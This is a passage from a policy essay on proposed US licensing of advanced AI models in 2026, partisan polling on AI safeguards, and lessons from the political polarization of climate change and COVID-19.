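Critics of licensing often pointed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and directs money and careers accordingly. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its donors had funded much of the research and advocacy on that danger. Politico reported in October 2023 that this funding included fellowships that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received money from the movement's largest funder, co-sponsored SB 1047.

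By then effective altruism had a bad name. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent donors, was convicted of fraud in November 2023 after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for nearly destroying a successful company. Opponents could now describe licensing as the project of a small, rich and untrustworthy network. That made its sincere supporters, the Baptists in Andreessen's analogy, look almost as bad as the bootleggers, who stood to profit from it.

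The complaint about influence is reasonable, because a few donors paid for much of the expertise that legislators relied on, and voters are entitled to know that. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of AI is a sales pitch. People who want to stop the most advanced models because they expect a catastrophe are sincere, even if they are wrong, and a company that uses their fears to gain an advantage is doing something different. Bankman-Fried's fraud also has no bearing on whether a test for bioweapons works.

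### Is a licence for code a licence for speech?

The objection about speech is an old one. John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) attacked the English government's requirement that printers get official approval before publishing. American courts are still especially suspicious of rules that make speakers get permission in advance. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. People who publish model weights argue that the weights deserve the same protection.

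It isn't obvious that model weights count as protected speech. People can read source code, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights to learn what their author thinks. Courts also separate what code expresses from what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld limits on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the limits targeted the program's function. A licensing agency that tested only whether a model could break into a power grid could similarly argue that it was regulating function.

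Licensing would be harder to defend if the agency judged a model's opinions. Trump's order on "woke AI" affects only what the government buys, but a licensing agency that applied the same standard could keep a model off the market. The law's drafters can reduce this danger by listing the tests the agency may use and barring it from considering political content.

The conflict between licensing and liberty is harder to resolve through careful legal drafting when models are open. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before publication is more valuable than it would be for a chatbot that a company can switch off, and the developer can't promise much about what will happen afterwards. Even a narrow licence would probably restrict open publication more than it restricts closed products.

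### Who would hold the power to refuse?

A licensing agency could deny a company a license because its model is dangerous or because the president dislikes its chief executive, and outsiders might struggle to tell which. Libertarians are no longer the only people who worry about this. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the company later circulated a draft bill in Congress that contained many protections against the government.

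*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

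A licensing agency can block a model simply by withholding approval. Anthropic's draft does nearly the opposite, letting a model go ahead unless the government wins in court. That would give a company strong protection against a vindictive official, but a court case takes time, and a dangerous model may do its damage before the case is decided.

A government without a licensing agency still has power over AI developers. The Trump administration had no licensing law in 2026, but it asked for early access to models, kept its testing framework secret and gave developers a deadline to hire auditors. A statute could at least require officials to publish their tests, explain their decisions and submit to judicial review. Civil liberties groups also don't always favour less regulation. Roll Call reported that the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the Trahan and Obernolte draft in June because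 it would have overridden state AI laws.

### How much permission the 2026 proposals require

The proposals in Congress range from an outright ban to a duty to test and report, and only a few would create a true licence.

| Proposal | Would a developer need permission to release a model? | Sponsors from both parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, for advanced systems, and superintelligence would be illegal | No: an independent who sits with the Democrats, and a Democrat |
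| Trahan–Obernolte bill (FRONTIER Act) | No, but the December version would let the government block dangerous models | Yes in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the December version |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | No, and the government would need a court order to block one | No sponsor |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | No, but companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and report them | Yes, though the talks had stalled by late September |

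The liberty objection applies most directly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls "the corporate death penalty". The bill also defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A hostile official could argue that some models already on sale qualify.

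Trahan and Obernolte were far more cautious. They took the FRONTIER Act from their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), and introduced it on 23 July. Obernolte sponsored it, and its five original co-sponsors included Trahan and another Republican, Scott Franklin of Florida. The bill set duties by developer size and required risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required licences for the evaluators, but not for the models.

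Anthropic's draft dropped even that requirement. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluated, as long as it didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

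Hashim thinks the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. But he credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developers' control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws after safety advocates attacked the draft. Anthropic had again asked for rules that suited it, but they were hardly the kind of barrier to new competitors that Sacks describes.

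In this group, only the proposals that let developers release a model without prior approval attracted sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, is another Democratic bill. But Republicans have sometimes supported stricter rules. Hawley endorsed a full licensing system in 2023, and in September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep models trained with more than 10^26 operations off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. That threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released the following year.

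## Do voters divide by party over AI safeguards?

Democratic and Republican voters are much closer together on AI safeguards than their parties are in Congress, where the bills that would make developers wait for official approval have come mainly from Democrats. In polls from 2026, Democratic and Republican voters supported safety tests and off switches at nearly equal rates. They disagreed more about how serious AI's risks are, and most about how well President Trump was handling them.

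### Worry about AI

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

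By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to be strongly concerned about AI's risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" in a poll conducted for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans partly reflects how strongly people feel, because the 29% excludes Republicans who see moderate risks as well as those who see none.

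Democrats also worry more than Republicans about their own jobs. In a survey from early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

In three polls in 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but the gap between the parties was wider each time. YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view, a gap of 5 points. In late July, YouGov found 68% and 56%, a gap of 12. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC then polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22.

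The Republican figure had already dropped by July and hardly moved between then and late September, so the drop doesn't seem to be a response to Trump, who spent much of September dismissing warnings about AI. The gap between the parties widened after July mostly because the Democratic figure changed, though some of the widening may come from the change of pollster. Two weeks after Trump blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces", more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

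Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

### Support for named safeguards

Democrats and Republicans agree most closely when a pollster describes a safeguard and asks whether they want it. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI regulation. Seventy-two percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. Eighty-four percent of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said that companies should not build AI until they can control it. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed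 off switch, and 87% and 82%, respectively, wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI.

The 5-point gap on loss of control may not be a real difference. A poll of about 1,000 people includes only 400 or 500 from each party, so the party figures are less precise than the overall ones. AP-NORC's May poll of 1,117 adults (2026) had a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample, 5.8 for Democrats and 5.9 for Republicans. For a question that splits each party evenly, the margin on the gap between them is √(5.8² + 5.9²), or about 8 points. It shrinks to about 6 when more than 80% of each party agree. A 5-point gap in a sample of similar size is smaller than either margin.

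The Institute's questions also made agreement easy, since few people would say they oppose an off switch, and the questions included no drawback. Quinnipiac included one when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% of adults said yes, while 9% said no. If Republicans are 28% of adults, then even if all the opponents were Republicans, they would make up only about a third of the party.

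Trump's voters mostly want some form of oversight too. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll for Politico in which only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. "Broad principles" is vague enough to include the voluntary framework that Trump ordered a month later, so the poll doesn't show that his voters wanted much more oversight than that.

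Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported that a July poll found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for safety tests designed by the government. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. They also agreed on the importance of protecting workers and promoting innovation. But Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about the economy and foreign competition.

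### How a 5-point gap and a 65-point gap can both be right

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. This 65-point gap is thirteen times the gap on loss of control.

The two results are compatible because the AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should deal with a problem, while Annenberg asked people to choose between the candidates in a bitter presidential election. A Republican who wants Congress to prevent a loss of control can also prefer Trump to Harris as the president who signs the law.

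| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Congress should address loss of control | AI Policy Institute | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
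| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% | −36 points |
| Harris would have done better than Trump | Annenberg | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

This pattern also appears within single surveys, so differences between pollsters can't explain it. Annenberg's respondents were 24 points apart by party on whether the government had done too little and 65 points apart on Harris. The statement about government falls in the middle of the table, perhaps because agreeing with it means both wanting more rules and criticising a government that Trump leads.

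The third survey in the table, *Trump and AI*, is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September 2026. Among its Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation, and 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy at a time when he was telling the country that "whoever wins AI wins". Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the Republicans must have given both answers.

Many other Republicans supported Trump without endorsing his AI policy. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, nearly twice the share who approved of his AI policy. Only 18% disapproved of that policy, while 42% weren't sure. When asked what Trump prioritized in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety.

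The 65-point gap is also small for a question comparing Trump and Harris. Annenberg asked the same question about eight policy areas, and AI regulation had the narrowest gap. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Twenty-two percent of each party said Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. So the question would probably have split the parties on almost any subject.

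### Trust changed sides with the presidency

People can want a rule and still doubt the government that would enforce it. Pew Research Center asked about this in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again from 17 to 23 February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. The table shows the share of people with "not too much" or no confidence in the government.

| Little or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
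|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans. Most of the change came from Democrats, whose doubt rose by 20 points while Republican doubt fell by 9.

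The national total rose only from 62% to 67%, because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and that the figure had been largely consistent since 2023. That overall figure does not show the changes within each party.

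The reversal seems to have come quickly. In March 2025, about two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. Republicans were therefore already the more trusting party, though the levels can't be compared with those in the table because Pew worded this question differently.

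Democrats seem to distrust how Trump's government will regulate AI, rather than regulation itself. In the same survey, 54 percent of them trusted the European Union, which has a much stricter AI law, to regulate AI, while a third of Republicans did. People who had turned against AI regulation would be unlikely to trust the EU with it.

That doubt could be simple partisanship, but it could also be a reasonable response to Trump revoking Biden's order on testing and reporting. A Democrat who wanted those rules had grounds for losing confidence. Republicans had less reason to change their minds. A person who distrusts government regulation because officials are slow and ill-informed should distrust it under either president, and most Republicans still did in 2026. The 9-point fall suggests that a minority of them had been thinking of Biden when they answered in 2024.

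The reversal means that a safeguard can lose support in whichever party is out of power because of who would enforce it. CBS News found Democrats and independents doubtful that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were generally divided. Under a Democratic president, Republicans would probably be the more doubtful group.

### Opinion of AI companies

Views of the industry have shifted in a similar way. Pew found almost no party gap in 2024 on whether companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to doubt that they would. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the country's most visible companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps,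 with Republicans rating them higher.

Republican voters came to like OpenAI, the best-known AI company, more than Democrats did. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the fight over "woke AI," in which Republican politicians accused AI companies of censoring conservatives. Trump's embrace of the industry may have influenced Republican voters more than the complaints about its chatbots did. OpenAI had also upset some people by moving away from its nonprofit origins, which may have bothered Democrats more.

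Anthropic is the exception, entering the ranking in 2026 with a gap of 1 point between the parties. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap suggests that Republicans did not simply adopt the president's view of the company. They may not have known about the dispute, or they may have sided with Anthropic.

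Voters in both parties distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, and 3% had a lot. This distrust makes it risky for an AI company to lead a campaign for safety rules, even when voters like the rules.

### Falling behind China

In these polls, the strongest argument against strict safeguards is that China would gain from them. Opinion depends heavily on whether the question raises that possibility.

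Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of every group, although Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose speed. However, Fox News did not describe the careful option as one in which the United States would lose its lead.

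*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's September poll, in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and "potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

Some people who would accept a chance of extinction to stay ahead of China may think China would build the same systems anyway, with less care, so that slowing down would increase the danger. Others may call extinction a "real possibility" while thinking it very unlikely. The Politico question doesn't separate these views.

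Competition with China is not most people's main concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults called it highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. Competition matters politically because it is one of the few reasons Republicans who are worried about AI have to oppose slowing AI down, and Trump often makes this argument.

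### Who paid, and how wording moves the numbers

Most of these polls come from universities, research centres and news organisations with no obvious stake in AI policy. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that the university pays for all its polls, and the Associated Press and NORC funded their May survey themselves. Fox News hires a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to work together.

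Two of the sponsors have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute almost certainly wanted readers to conclude that most voters support AI safety, since it called its report *The AI Safety Majority*. American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for tighter chip export rules, worked with YouGov in May 2026 to survey 1,000 Americans about China and its access to American technology. The one-page release of *Trump and AI* names no sponsor, so it deserves similar caution.

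A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing which safeguards to ask about and leaving out their drawbacks. But pollsters with no stake in the result also found large majorities for independent standards and human control, so the Institute's polling probably did not create the agreement between the parties. Its exact percentages are less reliable than that general finding.

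Ordinary choices about wording can matter just as much, as the question of which party is better on AI shows.

| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 17–20 April, registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September, voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, published 29 September, registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |
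| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, adults | 23% | 21% | 56% |

In the Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked a party. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party or both equally, and more than half did, including 39% who trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Much of the apparent loyalty in the Fox poll may therefore come from people who had no real preference but had to choose.

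Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead on AI, while Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) had reported a 2-point Republican lead in a Times poll two weeks earlier. Quinnipiac asked which party could do a better job, and accepted "no difference" only if people volunteered it. The Times asked which party voters trusted more, but that change in wording hardly seems enough to explain a 15-point gap. Opinion may have moved during a month of alarming news, or one sample may have leaned further towards one party. Either way, a single poll is poor evidence that a party "owns" the issue.

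Trump's approval ratings on AI range from 19% to 31%, mostly because pollsters counted different shares of people as undecided. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports 26% and 56% among registered voters in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Trump and AI* reports 19% and 52%, with the other 29% unsure. Among people with an opinion, his approval was 32% in the first two polls and 27% in the third.

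### Do party cues cause the gaps?

These polls can't show whether party leaders caused the gaps. That would take experiments that randomly attach party cues to AI safeguards, and few appear to exist. Two recent experiments come close: one attached a party to a chatbot, and the other asked people about safeguards without mentioning parties.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people hear that it favours the other side. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. They instructed ChatGPT to try to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation while staying truthful.

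Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The control group saw a blank screen. The second group read that chatbots have biases which AI companies try to correct, but not which way those biases lean. The third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The fourth got a stronger version of that warning, which also mentioned Sam Altman's possible political ties and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House.

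People then rated their agreement with the original belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The share of people who abandoned their belief completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

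Both partisan warnings also had a significantly larger effect than the general message about bias, so people were reacting to the suggestion that ChatGPT was against their party, not merely to news that it had flaws. After the stronger warning, they wrote and argued more in the conversation.

The warnings affected Democrats as well as Republicans, despite years of complaints about "woke AI". Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the warnings largely eliminated that difference. The estimated effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Strong partisans reacted no more than weak ones.

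These results show that a partisan label can damage an AI product's credibility within minutes, but not that it would reduce support for testing the product. Someone who believes that ChatGPT favours the other party might want more outside tests. The stronger warning slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers measured everything straight after the conversation, so the damage may fade.

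Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied which kinds of AI rules people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for governing AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether it was national or international. This let them measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

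People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

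Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right did not predict which kind of proposal they preferred or whether they thought AI needed regulation. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to want rules, while trust in government had no clear effect. The result on trust fits the American polls, in which Democrats lost faith in the regulator but still wanted regulation.

The left-right finding is limited evidence about the United States, because Americans were only 14% of the sample and a division among them could disappear in the combined figures. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in Brazil and China, and an American's place on that scale is not the same as party loyalty. But if safety rules naturally appealed to the left, some sign of it should have appeared across the seven countries. None did, which suggests that whatever divides Americans over such rules comes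 more from American politics than from the rules themselves.

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found clearer divisions, but on economic questions. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada about who would gain and lose from AI, then sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The groups ranged from people who expected AI to help workers and lower prices to people who expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. The optimists preferred retraining and education, while those who felt threatened wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses. These beliefs tended to follow party lines.

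The researchers argue that politicians could exploit those divisions, so the choice of argument for a safeguard matters. A senator who presents outside testing as a way to keep AI under control would appeal to a concern that both parties share almost equally. Presenting it as protection for jobs would also win wide support, since most people in each party want the government to protect workers. But Democrats are 18 points more likely to fear for their own jobs, and the two parties may want very different policies in response.

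## What happened when climate change and public health became partisan?

Americans have been divided over climate change for decades and over COVID-19 for several years, so researchers know much more about how those splits formed than about the newer one over AI. The climate research deals mostly with what caused the split. The pandemic research also shows harm from the split, because researchers could use voter rolls to compare deaths among Democrats and Republicans.

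### How the climate gap opened

When Gallup asked Americans in 1997 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, about half of each party said yes. By 2001 the party gap was about 11 points, with 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans saying yes. By 2010 it was about 41 points (70% and 29%), mostly because Republicans had changed their minds. The Republican share then stayed near 30%, while the Democratic share rose to about 82% by 2021.

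The parties also disagree about urgency. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that 73% of Americans believed by 2020 that global warming was happening, but only 22% of Republicans called it a high or very high priority.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, blame Democratic politicians more than Republican ones for the change among Republican voters. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track cues from party leaders in news coverage over the same years. Scepticism rose and fell with those cues, especially the ones from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash, in which Republicans heard Democratic leaders championing the issue and moved the other way.

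Polls and news coverage can move together for other reasons. In 2009 House Democrats passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, so Republicans heard more from Democrats about the climate just as higher energy prices became a real prospect. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which 3,000 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read party cues about climate change. They treat the results as further evidence that the cues cause scepticism.

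*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. How much news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the news should have mattered about equally for both. Tesler also found that opinion on climate varied with the amount of partisan rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment.

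Cues have this much influence partly because few people can judge climate science for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes voters relying on mental shortcuts, such as their party's position, often with little regard for accuracy. Politicians don't fully control the subject, though. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analysed speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that the parties adapted what they said about climate change to news stories and outside events.

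If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats who campaign for a safeguard may reduce Republican support for it, even when they argue well. Some Democrats have drawn a similar conclusion about climate policy. Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?* describes a push within the party in 2026 to talk about affordability instead. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island told colleagues to ignore calls to stop talking about climate, and he has a point, because a party will struggle to pass a law about a problem it never mentions.

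### Disliking the remedy, doubting the problem

People may also reject evidence of a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others read about a free-market remedy, such as innovation in green technology.

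Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation as a remedy for climate change believed temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about a free-market remedy. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief. Logically, it shouldn't have affected Republicans' belief either, since a carbon tax has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

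Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This makes it hard to explain the climate result by a hostility to science that only Republicans have.

The 33-point difference is large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants across both parties. If 30 Republicans read each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 23 points, so the true effect could be from 10 to 56 points. The experiment also can't fully separate reactions to the remedy from reactions to the party behind it. Most Republicans in 2014 knew that Democrats favoured carbon limits, so mentioning a carbon tax may have worked as a party cue.

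If solution aversion applies to AI, a Republican who first hears about AI risk from a senator proposing a licence will be more likely to doubt the risk. The polls show little sign of this so far, since Republicans were nearly as willing as Democrats to have Congress address loss of control over AI. But fear of strict regulation and cues from Trump could each explain part of the gap between the parties in how serious they think AI's risks are. Researchers could test for solution aversion cheaply by describing the same AI danger to everyone and randomly varying whether the proposed remedy is a licence, voluntary testing or better security tools sold by private companies.

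### COVID-19 by party

Democrats and Republicans began to behave differently within months of the pandemic's start. In June 2020, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Pew they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time in the past month. By August the figures were 92% and 76%, and the gap had narrowed from 23 points to 16 as shops and states began to require masks.

Phone data showed a similar difference in distancing. A team led by the psychologist Anton Gollwitzer tracked 15 million smartphones a day between March and May 2020. In counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, people reduced their movement and their visits to non-essential businesses 14% less than in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Distancing was more strongly associated with a county's vote than with its population density or number of COVID-19 cases.

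The partisan gap was also large for Covid vaccines. By October 2021, 90% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to the health research organisation KFF. Trump's administration had funded much of the vaccines' development and he claimed credit for them, so if voters simply copied their leader, the gap should have been smaller.

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records, which showed each person's party before the pandemic. It used deaths from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, county and age group would have died without the pandemic. It counted deaths above that number as excess deaths and reported them as a percentage of the expected number.

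| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The parties' excess death rates were almost equal until every adult could get a vaccine. After that, the Republican rate was 43% higher than the Democratic one. That percentage compares only deaths beyond the number expected. For every 1,000 expected deaths in each party after March 2021, 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats died. The difference is 77 deaths, or about 6.5% of the Democratic total.

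The timing and geography both fit an explanation based on vaccines. After vaccines became available, the Republican excess was concentrated in counties with lower vaccination rates, and the parties barely differed in the most vaccinated counties. But Wallace and colleagues had no individual vaccination records. Republicans may also have differed from Democrats in health, income or insurance in ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived.

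The gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats came mostly from Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant over the whole pandemic period. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The estimates also shrank before publication. The 2022 working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reported a gap of 10.4 points after vaccines became available, compared with 7.7 in the published version. It also reported a Republican rate 76% higher than the Democratic one over the whole pandemic, compared with 15% in the published version.

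Republicans wore masks and kept their distance less than Democrats in 2020, but they did not die at a noticeably higher rate that year. One likely reason is that masks and distancing also protect other people, so skipping them harms members of both parties, whereas a vaccine mostly protects the person who takes it. The early outbreaks also hit large cities, where more Democrats live. The wide party gap in behaviour did not produce a matching gap in deaths until Republicans were more likely to refuse vaccines, which were very effective.

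### Two vaccines, introduced differently

Americans fought much more over requiring the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine than the hepatitis B vaccine, although both viruses are sexually transmitted and can cause cancer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B in the 1990s, and states added the vaccine to their school requirements with little argument. In 2006 the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12, and legislators in dozens of states fought over whether to require it.

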